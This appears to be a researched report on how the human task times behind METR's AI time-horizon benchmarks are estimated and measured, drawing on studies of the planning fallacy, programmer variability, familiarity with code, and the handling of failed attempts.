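People commit the planning fallacy when they believe their own project will go as planned even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the fallacy in 1979, distinguished two ways of predicting how long a project will take. People who take the inside view work out the project's steps and add up the time for each, while those who take the outside view look at how long similar projects took.

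The best-known experiments are by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They asked 37 psychology students nearing the end of an honours thesis to predict when they would hand it in. On average the students expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5, excluding four who had not finished when the records ended. Asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it could, they predicted 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished even by then. The predictions still had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer usually did.

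In a later experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. Plans for the work made up 71% of their thoughts, past experience 7%, and possible problems 3%, so they were evidently taking the inside view. When they explained why earlier projects had been late, they tended to blame temporary circumstances, which made those projects seem a poor guide to the next one.

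Buehler and colleagues then tested whether the outside view would help. They gave 123 students a computer assignment and asked some of them to recall how close to the deadline they usually finished. This made almost no difference. Others also had to work out when they would finish this assignment if they behaved as usual, and describe how that might happen. On average, these students predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, while the control group predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. But their individual predictions were no more accurate. They erred in both directions instead of just underestimating, and their average error was 1.9 days, against 1.8 in the control group.

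All these studies measure when people finish, not how long they work. The computer assignment took about an hour, so the control group's predictions were mostly about when they would do it. This difference may explain why the planning fallacy looks so strong in this research, while Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's wider review found no general bias in estimates of working time. A benchmark's human time is working time, so it excludes evenings off and other courses.

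### Judging how long other people will take

A benchmark author who estimates how long an expert would need is predicting someone else's time. In the final experiment by Buehler and colleagues, observers predicted when other students would finish the computer assignment. The observers used past experience more than the students did, and their predictions were too late rather than too early. They may have relied on what usually happens because it is hard to picture another person's plans.

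A study of teams building Lego models comes closer to the benchmark case because it measured working time. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that two-person teams spent 36 minutes of total working time, 55% more than they had predicted, and four-person teams spent 53 minutes, 75% more than predicted. Students from another university also predicted the times, and the actual times exceeded their predictions by 45% for two-person teams and 140% for four-person teams. These outsiders thought extra people would save work and overlooked the time people spend coordinating. Their predictions for the two-person teams, whose work was more like a benchmark task for one person, were about as accurate as the builders' own.

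So outsiders erred in opposite directions in the two studies. Jørgensen notes that the best developer is not always the right person to estimate novices' work, and that an outsider with less know-how sometimes estimates it better. These findings don't justify a fixed upward or downward correction to benchmark estimates.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI tools speed up skilled programmers. Their trial, run by METR, also produced striking evidence on how programmers judge task time. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed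 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). For a task that takes an hour without AI, they would have forecast 46 minutes, later believed it took 48, and actually taken 71. Even at the low end of the interval, the task would have taken 61 minutes, over a quarter longer than they believed.

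The developers were much better at telling long tasks from short ones than at judging how a new way of working, in this case with AI, affected their time. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. No developer did the same task both with and without AI. The developers logged the times themselves, but Becker and colleagues had screen recordings for many tasks and found a similar slowdown with other measures of time.

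Outside experts forecast less accurately than the developers. Becker and colleagues gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists a detailed description of the study and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted a 39% time saving and the machine-learning specialists 38%.

The 19% slowdown applies to AI tools from early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

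METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One reported avoiding work that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer AI speeds developers up considerably, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

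The first trial's finding about misjudgement therefore still stands, but the second trial can't show whether developers have become better judges. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial's data and estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so developers may have had some idea of where AI would help. The trial also showed that measured times for unaided work are becoming harder to collect, because fewer programmers are now willing to work without AI.

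### What reduces the error, and what has failed

Warnings don't remove anchoring. The instructions in the experiments above often said outright that the customer's figure was worthless. Jørgensen and Grimstad conclude in *Avoiding Irrelevant and Misleading Information When Estimating Development Effort* that the only really effective remedy is never to see the misleading information. Jørgensen recommends that someone other than the estimators prepare a stripped-down specification, and that anyone who knows the desired answer stay out of the process. Blacking out irrelevant passages may help, but he considers it second best. For a benchmark, the equivalent would be to keep raters from seeing one another's estimates or how AI systems have done on the task.

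According to Grimstad and Jørgensen, combining independent estimates is the best-supported method for reducing inconsistency. If single estimates have a standard deviation of a factor of two, the geometric mean of four independent estimates has a standard deviation of a factor of about 1.4. Averaging does not reduce an error that all four raters share, such as one caused by reading the same misleading task description.

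Records of similar tasks can correct a bias, but only if people use them. The students who only recalled their past lateness made the same error again. Those who applied it to the new task gave estimates that were no longer biased, but were no more precise. Jørgensen considers experience with similar projects an advantage, but warns that expertise is narrower than people assume.

Breaking a job into parts tends to raise the total estimate, which helps only if the estimate would otherwise have been too low. Checklists work similarly, by reminding estimators of activities they might forget. They are a common recommendation, but Grimstad and Jørgensen say their effect on consistency still needs research.

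Trying to choose better estimators has limited value. Jørgensen finds that length of experience is a poor guide to who will estimate accurately, and that the most confident people are typically the most over-optimistic. Past accuracy helps a little. If one of two professionals was more optimistic last time, there is about a 70% chance that the same person will be more optimistic next time, compared with 50% by chance.

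Hannay, in *Better Software Effort Estimation*, sees no substantial improvement in the accuracy of estimates over several decades. Practice alone does not seem to make people good at estimating, and Hannay argues that neither historical data nor prompt feedback on results corrects over-optimism, overconfidence or inconsistency by itself. That is slightly too pessimistic about estimated ranges, which improved somewhat when professionals learned the outcome after every task. When nobody has completed a benchmark task under timed conditions, its raters have no outcome to learn from.

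## How much task time varies with the person and with familiarity

Timing someone who does the task removes the need to guess, but the result depends on who is timed. Two qualified people can take very different times on the same task, and one person's speed can vary widely from task to task. Someone who already knows the code may need a small fraction of the time a newcomer needs.

### The "28 to 1" programmer

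For decades the best-known figure on this subject was 28 to 1, the ratio of the slowest to the fastest debugging time in an experiment that Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant published in 1968. The experiment compared how fast people programmed at a terminal connected to a shared computer with how fast they programmed when they had to hand in a program and wait for the results. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote and debugged two programs, one to evaluate algebraic expressions and one to find the way through a maze. They did one at a terminal and the other with a simulated two-hour wait for each set of results. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6.

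In *Programmer Variability* (1981), Dickey went back to the original data behind the 28 to 1 ratio. The 170-hour programmer had worked in machine language and had to wait for results, while the 6-hour programmer had used a high-level language at a terminal. The ratio therefore combined differences between people with differences between languages and computer systems. Dickey attributed a ratio of only 5 to 1 to the programmers. The widely read journal version of the study had left out the individual times, and Dickey traced the spread of the 28 to 1 figure from that version to a NATO conference, the trade press and several textbooks.

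In *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, Prechelt (1999) found a ratio of 14 to 1 between the slowest and fastest times when he compared only people who had worked under the same conditions, and 9.5 to 1 after also excluding those who used machine language. Dickey and Prechelt divided the data differently, and with so few programmers, one slow person can change the ratio a lot. Prechelt also objected to comparing the slowest person with the fastest at all, because the ratio rises with the number of people tested.

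### Typical differences between programmers

Prechelt collected 1,491 timings of 614 people on 61 tasks and split each group into a slower and a faster half. The median person in the slower half usually took about twice as long as the median person in the faster half. Between the slowest and fastest quarters, the ratio was typically 2 or 3. Most of these people were students, but the ratio between the halves was similar, at 1.9, in a 1984 study by Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister in which 166 professionals from 35 organisations did the same task.

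Even within one set of times, the measured variation depends greatly on which times are compared. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) describes a later experiment by Prechelt in which the people who used Java took between 3.8 and 63 hours, a ratio of 17. A quarter of them finished within 7.25 hours and three quarters within 18.5, a ratio of 2.55.

In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen analysed 21 tasks from four data sets, most of them on professionals. On average, a programmer faster than 90% of the group worked four times as fast as one who was faster than only 10%.

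The measured rate of AI progress depends partly on whether people differ more on long tasks than on short ones. Prechelt found no sign that they do, and the trend pointed slightly the other way. Jørgensen thinks people do differ more on complex tasks, partly because 16 carefully chosen developers differed widely on a web project that took 41 hours on average. That is a single project, and neither analysis covers tasks lasting several weeks.

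### Variation between people and within one person

A task may take a long time because the programmer is slow or because a normally fast programmer got stuck. One timing per person can't separate the two, so researchers need to time each person on several tasks. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (Nichols, 2020) uses the records of 494 programmers who all wrote the same ten small programs in C, in a course that the Software Engineering Institute taught mostly to working professionals. Each program took a few hours, and the programmers recorded their own time until the program passed its tests.

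On single exercises, the slowest programmer took up to 55 times as long as the fastest, but few people were consistently among the fastest or slowest. If we rank all 494 programmers by speed on each exercise, the average programmer's best and worst ranks are 249 places apart. All but 12 beat the average time on at least one exercise, and 415 were slower than average on at least one.

To separate variation between people from variation within one person, an analyst first compares each time with the group's typical time for that exercise, which removes differences in exercise length. A programmer who takes 30% less than the typical time on all ten exercises adds to the variation between people, while one who takes 30% less on five and 30% more on the other five adds to the variation within people. Nichols found that about half the variation was within people. Jørgensen reanalysed the same records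 using logarithms, which give very slow times less weight, and put the share at 37%. In a separate group of 20 professionals who each did five tasks, the share was 36%.

Nichols describes the variation within people as day-to-day, but the data can't establish that. Nobody did the same exercise twice, so the variation also includes how well each exercise suited the person. For example, a programmer who knows statistics will be quick on a statistics exercise on any day.

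Jørgensen's results for the 494 programmers can be expressed as factors, like the estimation errors earlier. Times for the same exercise have a standard deviation of about a factor of 1.8. The programmers' usual speeds differ by a factor of about 1.6, and one person's times vary around their usual speed by a factor of about 1.4. (These factors combine by adding their variances on a logarithmic scale.) If the factor of 1.4 also applies to the short tasks in Jones's records, where estimates had a typical error of a factor of two, then about a quarter of the variance in those errors came from how the work happened to go, and better judgement could not have removed that part.

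Based on these figures, a human time from one randomly chosen programmer is typically off by a factor of 1.8, while the geometric mean of four programmers' times is typically off by a factor of about 1.3. Timing one programmer on a hundred tasks doesn't help in the same way. Good and bad luck would average out, but an unusually slow programmer would make all hundred human times too long, which would raise AI time horizons without changing their doubling time.

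Studies can find tenfold differences between the fastest and slowest programmers even if most programmers differ much less. McConnell, in *What Does 10x Mean?*, calls tenfold differences between equally experienced programmers one of the most replicated results in software engineering. But the gap between the extremes grows with the size of the group. If times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.8, the slowest person will typically take 7 times as long as the fastest in a group of 12, 10 times in a group of 25, and 36 times in a group of 494. With the same spread, a typical slow programmer takes only about twice as long as a typical fast one.

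### Why work times have a long tail

Work times, like the overruns in company records, have a lower limit but no upper one. Prechelt found the resulting long tail of slow times in every type of task except reviewing, where people look for defects in a document and can decide they are finished at almost any point.

Task times are skewed partly because they can't fall below zero and partly because the things that slow people down tend to multiply each other's effects. Suppose a task takes 2 hours if all goes well, and three problems can each double the time: the programmer doesn't know the software library, starts with a poor design, or runs into an obscure bug. If each problem independently affects half of all programmers, then out of eight people, on average one takes 2 hours, three take 4, three take 8 and one takes 16. The slowest person is far from the rest on an ordinary scale, but the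 pattern is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is an equal step.

With many such factors, the logarithms of the times approach a bell curve, and statisticians call the times themselves lognormal. Jørgensen tested six types of curve on the 21 tasks. A lognormal curve fit best for ten of them, and a similar lopsided curve with a thinner tail fit best for another ten, so "roughly lognormal" is a fair description. The curves describe productivity, which Jørgensen defines as one divided by the time, but if productivity is lognormal, so is the time.

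### Which average to use

When task times are skewed, different kinds of average give different results. Suppose five programmers take 2, 3, 4, 6 and 18 hours to complete the same task. In the last column of the table, the slowest time is 36 hours instead of 18.

| Summary | Result | If the slowest takes 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest time | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Median | 4.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
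| Geometric mean | 4.8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Arithmetic mean | 6.6 hours | 10.2 hours |

A manager who pays by the hour needs the arithmetic mean, because multiplying it by five gives the correct total for the five people (33 hours). METR's geometric mean suits time horizons because the calculation uses the logarithm of human time. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted the success of AI systems better than the arithmetic mean did. The median is even less affected by extreme times, but with two people it equals the arithmetic mean.

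The drawback of using the fastest time to estimate how long an expert needs is that it falls as more people attempt the task. With a spread of a factor of 1.8, the fastest of two people typically takes about 70% of the geometric mean time, and the fastest of five takes about half. If a benchmark had five timings for each short task and one for each long task, using the fastest would halve the human times of the short tasks without changing those of the long ones, which would make AI progress look faster than it is. Kwa and colleagues tried both the best and the worst time on tasks that at least two people had completed, and report that their results were largely robust to changes of this kind.

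### How much familiarity with the code matters

Programmers in these experiments mostly faced code that was equally new to all of them, whereas people in a job usually work on code they know. Kwa and colleagues compared the two situations using real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The repository's maintainers recorded how long they took to resolve several issues. METR then gave some of the same issues to outside contractors from the group it used to time benchmark tasks, and a maintainer graded the solutions. Four issues have times from both maintainers and contractors.

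| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing file | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Change the weighting in a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min |
| Second half of an issue that METR split in two | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min |

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The contractors' work wasn't always as good, either. The solution to the statistical job needed changes before the maintainers could use it. Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques in the code, and one had to ask for an explanation of bootstrapping, a standard way of measuring statistical uncertainty.

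METR also ran three AI models from 2024 on these jobs, and their results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The best of them, OpenAI's o1, had a time horizon of 39 minutes. It should therefore have succeeded well over half the time if the jobs took 5 to 20 minutes, as they did for the maintainers, but less than half the time if they took 69 to 113 minutes, as they did for the contractors. Its average score over the four jobs was 0.43 out of 1, and the other two models scored 0.36 and 0.09. None of the three models succeeded in writing the comments in about 30 attempts, although a maintainer needed only five minutes. Kwa and colleagues conclude that time horizons may correspond better to the work of someone new to the code than to the work of someone who knows it.

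Four jobs are very little evidence for this, and the agreement may be partly coincidence. According to Kwa and colleagues, the models had the tool knowledge that the contractors lacked but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

The ratio of 5 to 18 times also probably doesn't apply to longer tasks. Contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than maintainers on all four jobs, but the ratio was much lower for the one job that took a maintainer 20 minutes. We would expect this if newcomers need a bit over an hour to get oriented and then work at a fairly normal speed. If so, a job that takes a maintainer eight hours would take a contractor about nine and a half.

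Other METR timings fit this pattern. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real repairs to open-source programs, with estimated times for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's baseliners, who had no such preparation, tried four repairs estimated at under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. They also tried two estimated at one to four hours, and took between two and three hours on each. Errors in the estimates could also have produced these results. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of baseliners and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer.

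If unfamiliarity adds a fixed amount of time, it lengthens short tasks by a much larger factor than long ones. The measured doubling time would then depend on whether researchers used newcomers' times or maintainers' times. But unfamiliarity must add more time to very long tasks, because a large project has more to learn. Kwa and colleagues note that junior engineers often take weeks to begin contributing value at a new company, and that settling in can last from a few weeks to more than a year. Part of the human time for a month-long task is therefore spent learning the project. They see this as a reason to watch for AI with a one-month horizon, because it might be able to pick up the context of a job as a new employee does.

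General experience is a poor substitute for familiarity. In the two data sets where Jørgensen could check, programmers with more years of experience tended to be slightly slower, with correlations between experience and productivity of −0.22 and −0.27. The first correlation comes from only 20 people and could easily be chance. Other studies have also found little or no relation. We can therefore infer little about how fast a benchmark's baseliners work from their years of experience.

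METR thinks its human times are probably longer than an expert would need for equivalent work in their own job, because its baseliners have much less context. Kwa and colleagues note that the baseliners are also probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the times too short. METR designs its tasks to need little context, so the gap due to context should be smaller than on its own repository, but nobody has measured it for the whole task suite.

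### What a human time has to specify

Researchers have to control how people are paid as well as their skill and knowledge of the code. METR gave its baseliners bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. They could also earn more by abandoning a difficult task and moving on to another, and Kwa and colleagues believe this led some to guess or give up early. A salaried employee might work more slowly and persist for longer.

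Researchers also have to set a standard for the finished work and decide what to do about people who don't meet it. Prechelt warns that in most of the experiments he collected, some people saved time by handing in poorer work. Jørgensen's data include a Java task that 100 professionals attempted and only 15 completed acceptably. Those 15 took similar times, and the 90th-percentile speed was only 1.26 times the 10th. The task's human time looks this precise only because it excludes the other 85 people.

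Task time also depends on the tools people use. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6. Task times for people using AI tools will therefore go out of date as the tools improve.

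It should also be clear whether the time is for a first attempt. People get faster at a task with practice, as ACCU's *Testing Testing 1 2* (2020) points out, and how long their first attempt takes depends on what they have done before. A baseliner can therefore provide only one first-attempt time per task, and may then be too practised to provide one for a similar task.

A well-defined human time might be the geometric mean time of first attempts by professional web developers. They would be new to the code, have no AI tools, earn a bonus for speed and have to pass a fixed set of tests, and the mean would be published with the share who failed. Even then, if developers vary as much as those in Nichols's course, about half of all pairs who fit this description will have times that differ by more than a factor of 1.7.

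## Where the human times behind the AI trend come from

METR got its human times in three ways. For tasks of a few seconds, METR employees answered questions in a web app that timed them. For most tasks between a minute and eight hours, METR hired professionals and timed their work. For most of the longest tasks, a researcher estimated how long a person would need. The evidence is therefore weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for judging the newest AI systems.

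### Three collections of tasks

METR's first two suites, TH1 and TH1.1, draw on the same three collections of tasks. Kwa and colleagues describe the make-up of TH1, and Barry gives the figures for TH1.1 in a March 2026 analysis for METR.

| Collection | Tasks in TH1 | Tasks in TH1.1 | Human time | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Timed METR employees |
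| HCAST | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Timed contractors, or estimates |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours | A fixed time limit |

SWAA stands for "software atomic actions", which are single steps in a programmer's work, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password or completing one word of code. METR's usual timing set-up adds a few seconds to tens of seconds, which is longer than a two-second task itself, so METR built a separate web app to time these tasks. The clock started once the employee had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. Three or four employees did each task. METR wrote 71 of these tasks before trying any AI system on them, and dropped five because more than one employee had failed them.

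HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies most of the suite, with tasks in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The baseliners worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems and generally had the same instructions. METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible, recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools. The clock on HCAST tasks included the time people spent reading the instructions, so human time means something slightly different above and below one minute.

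RE-Bench consists of machine learning research tasks, such as making a training program run faster without changing its behaviour. For these tasks, METR chose the time limit and measured how well people scored, the reverse of its usual procedure. It gave baseliners eight hours to get the best score they could, and set the pass mark at the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. The baseliners could use AI tools, so Kwa and colleagues think their scores may be too high. If so, a person without AI would need more than eight hours to reach the pass mark, and the human time is too short.

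### Who the baseliners were, and how often they tried

The baseliners for HCAST and RE-Bench were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, plus bonuses for success and speed.

For TH1, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The 249 attempts at SWAA tasks took seconds each, so nearly all those hours went on HCAST and RE-Bench. The paper's main text reports 558 attempts for those two, of which 286 succeeded, but an appendix reports the same number of successes out of about 460 attempts. The success rate was therefore between 51% and 62%.

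These successes cover 82 tasks, an average of about three and a half successes per task. Dividing the hours by the successes gives nearly nine hours of work per usable time. One of the paper's main authors wrote for METR nine months after it came out that making and timing tasks was so expensive that the team did the least it could to get a sufficiently robust result. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that the timings for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years, and the set is still incomplete.

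### How many of the times are estimates

In TH1, 21 human times were estimates, all for HCAST tasks, about one in five of that collection. METR had checked that every task was possible by having someone complete it at least once. Many of these people were METR staff testing the task under looser conditions, so Kwa and colleagues did not count their times as measured. But they used those times, along with measured times for similar tasks, to inform the estimates.

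According to Barry, a task may have no measured time because METR didn't ask anyone to do it, baseliners declined it, or everyone who tried it failed. A researcher then estimates the time, sometimes after consulting an expert.

According to METR's announcement of TH1.1, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 in TH1 to 31, while the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five. Estimates therefore account for 26 of the 31 long tasks, or 84%, up from 57% in TH1. Those 26 tasks make up 11% of the whole suite, but the total share of estimates is probably higher, since TH1 also had 13 estimated times for shorter tasks.

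The five measured long tasks in TH1.1 seem to be its RE-Bench tasks. TH1.1 contains exactly five RE-Bench tasks, all with a human time of eight hours. TH1 had six measured long tasks, and the appendix by Kwa and colleagues refers to six RE-Bench tasks (though their main text lists seven). If so, METR did not obtain any human time of eight hours or more by waiting for someone to finish. That would make sense, since it paid baseliners for at most eight hours.

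METR also changes human times after publishing them. When it built TH1.1, it kept 155 tasks from TH1 and revised the human times for 26 of them. Half of those 26 tasks had also changed.

### The suite of November 2026

TH2 has both measured and estimated times, and Faisal reports that most are estimates. Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix to "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining". Newsroom America also says the new tasks are "estimated" to take people far longer than those in the original suite.

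Timing people takes so many hours that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a task takes 27 hours, half of all attempts fail, and people who fail work as long as those who succeed. Getting three successful times would then take six attempts, or 162 hours of work. The 2,529 hours behind TH1 would be enough for about 15 such tasks.

METR is looking for cheaper methods. Another comment under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* mentions research on AI judges that would be calibrated and then estimate task lengths, removing the need for baseliners. Other options are to collect human data in more scalable ways or to use observational data. An AI judge would face the difficulty that Jones raised about language models and software estimates, because someone would still have to time people on 27-hour tasks to check its estimates for tasks of that length.

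### How far off a single time can be

Barry measured the random error in both kinds of human time. For measured times, Barry compared how long several baseliners took to complete the same task, treating each time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor. Barry estimated that 80% of single attempts take between about one-third and three times the task's true length.

For estimated times, Barry used tasks that had both an estimate and a successful attempt. METR made the estimates before the attempts, so the raters could not have copied the times from them. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the actual time. For a task that takes 8 hours, that range is 2 to 32 hours.

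We can compare these figures with company records if we assume, as Barry does, that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The shares in the last two rows come from that curve.

| Source of the time | Standard deviation | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers' estimates of short tasks (Jones) | factor of 2.0 | 68% | 95% |
| One timed attempt (Barry) | factor of 2.2 | 63% | 92% |
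| METR researcher's estimate (Barry) | factor of 2.9 | 49% | 81% |

METR's estimates look clearly worse than those in company records. Part of the gap comes from noise in the baseliners' times, which Barry used as the truth. If each of those times comes from two successful attempts, removing the noise would lower the factor from 2.9 to about 2.4. The rest isn't surprising, since most of SiP's developers were estimating jobs they would do themselves, in code they knew, while METR's researchers have to imagine a stranger doing unfamiliar work. Rounding also makes company estimates look more accurate than they are.

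A single timed attempt is only modestly better than an estimate, but METR can reduce the error by averaging several attempts. With four successful attempts, the geometric mean is typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Averaging estimates from four researchers would reduce the error less if they all relied on the same in-house test run.

This evidence has two gaps. Barry could only check estimates for tasks that somebody had completed under timed conditions, whereas METR relies on estimates mainly for tasks that nobody has completed that way, which may well be harder to judge. Barry's model also assumes that the errors centre on the true value, so it gives the size of the random error but can't show whether METR's researchers tend to guess too high or too low.

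### What happens to failed attempts

METR calculates measured times from successful attempts only. If one baseliner finishes a task in three hours and four others give up, the task's human time is three hours.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out failed attempts. To use them properly, they would need to know how the chance of success on each task rises with the time spent, which would take far more attempts than they could afford. They also wanted to exclude failures that had little to do with how long the task takes. Some baseliners lacked the expertise, and others stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were interrupted or bored. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess or to move on early to another task.

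The drawback is that people who succeed tend to be those who needed less time. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes human times too short, especially for longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. The eight-hour pay limit would have this effect even if nobody ever gave up early. Here is what happens if everyone works for up to eight hours and their times vary as much as Barry found:

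| Typical time without a limit | Share who finish in 8 hours | Geometric mean of those who finish |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

In this example, a task that really takes four times as long as another is recorded as taking only 1.7 times as long. The real effect depends on how strictly people kept to the limit, and it doesn't apply to estimated times. But it makes measured times of several hours suspect too.

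Survival analysis can use the failed attempts. Medical researchers developed it for trials in which some patients are still alive at the end, so only a minimum survival time is known for them. For a benchmark, a failed attempt of six hours would count as evidence that the task takes that person more than six hours. Suppose two baseliners finish a task in 2 and 4 hours, and another gives up after 6. METR's method gives a human time of 2.8 hours. Survival analysis gives about 4.3 hours, if we again assume the spread that Barry found. If the third person had given up after ten minutes, the estimate would stay at 2.8 hours, because nearly everyone needs more than ten minutes for such a task. People who quit at once to look for easier paid work therefore have little effect on the estimate.

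It works less well for people who quit because they are lost. The standard version assumes that giving up is unrelated to how much longer a person would have needed, and people who are stuck probably need longer than average. But someone who lacks the necessary expertise isn't qualified for the task and arguably shouldn't be counted. To choose between these corrections, METR would need to know why each attempt failed.

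The METR piece agrees that survival analysis would increase the human times. ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for failed human attempts makes AI time horizons 28–47% longer. This change is moderate compared with the noise in individual times, but averaging does not remove it.

### The baseliners' own time horizon

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, as if they were an AI system. It was about 1.5 hours, whereas one might expect about eight hours for people who have eight hours to work on a task.

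Kwa and colleagues warn against comparing this figure directly with the horizons of AI systems. Such a comparison would imply that AI overtook skilled professionals in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 with a horizon of 110 minutes. They think the human figure is artificially low because so many failures came from the payment scheme, which gave baseliners a reason to abandon a task for a better-paid one. AI systems have no such incentive. But baseliners also seem to have had some choice about which tasks to attempt, which should have raised their success rate and pushed the figure up.

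Most attempts by METR's baseliners failed on tasks much longer than 1.5 hours, so a measured time of four hours is often the typical time of the minority who finished. An AI system with a four-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing tasks that most of the professional baseliners failed, though some of them did not try very hard.

### Which choices make the times longer or shorter

Several of METR's other choices raise or lower the human times. The table lists the main ones, with the size of each effect where someone has measured it.

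| Choice | Effect on human times | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| Baseliners new to the code and the project | Longer | 5 to 18 times on small jobs from METR's own repository; unknown for the suite |
| Clock runs while people read the instructions | Longer | 25–75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes |
| Skilled baseliners | Shorter than for an average engineer | Unknown |
| Bonus for speed | Shorter | Unknown |
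| Only successful attempts count | Shorter | Including failures lengthens AI horizons by 28–47% |
| Geometric mean | Shorter | Arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher |
| AI tools allowed in RE-Bench | Shorter | Unknown |

The 25% figure comes from the METR piece and agrees well with Barry's measurements. Given the spread Barry found and three or four successful attempts per task, the arithmetic mean should be 22–26% above the geometric mean.

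Whether the baseliners were too fast or too slow depends on whom they are meant to represent. They were probably quicker than the average software engineer, but the METR piece notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be quicker still. METR's times are therefore too long for estimating when AI could replace the staff of a leading AI company, especially since those employees also know their own code.

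METR thinks its human times are probably too long overall because baseliners lack context. This seems right for short tasks, where getting oriented can take much of the time. It is less clear for measured tasks of several hours, because getting oriented takes a smaller share of the time and the failures that METR leaves out are more common. Measured times may therefore be longer than an experienced employee would need on short tasks, and shorter on long ones.

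The blog post *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* makes a more basic objection. It argues that designing tasks to need little context makes the comparison fair but less relevant, because most software development depends heavily on context, and people are good at using it. The author would prefer tasks with as much context as a normal programming job, and baseliners who already know that context. METR in effect responds by narrowing its claim, advising readers to think of a two-hour task as what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. The objection is about which work to measure, so it would stand even if METR's times were perfectly accurate for its own tasks.

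### Which lessons from project estimation carry over

Many of the causes of software project overruns don't apply to METR's time estimates. METR's researchers aren't bidding for work, so the winner's curse in its usual form doesn't arise, and no client or manager is pressing them for a low number. A benchmark task's specification stays fixed while someone works on it, whereas projects at Netcompany had change requests. Baseliners earn more for finishing early, so they have no reason to stretch the work to fill an estimate. It therefore doesn't make sense to correct METR's estimates using the 30% average overrun of software projects.

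Anchoring probably affects researchers' time estimates too, but less strongly than in the laboratory. When researchers estimate a time, they look at in-house test runs and at measured times for similar tasks. These numbers are relevant, unlike a customer's uninformed guess, so starting from them should usually help. But they could also bias many estimates in the same direction. For example, METR's employees may know its tasks and tools better than an outside contractor does. If that made their test runs faster, estimates based on those runs would be too low. Estimates based on measured times for similar tasks would also include the bias from leaving out failures.

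METR's calculation is overconfident in an unusual way because it uses a single time for each task, with no range. Barry notes that the current model ignores noise in task lengths. As a result, METR's published confidence intervals, though wide, reflect uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite but not about how long those tasks take. Cotra made a similar point about Claude Opus 4.6 and did not take its 12-hour horizon literally, partly because the times for long tasks are more often guesses.

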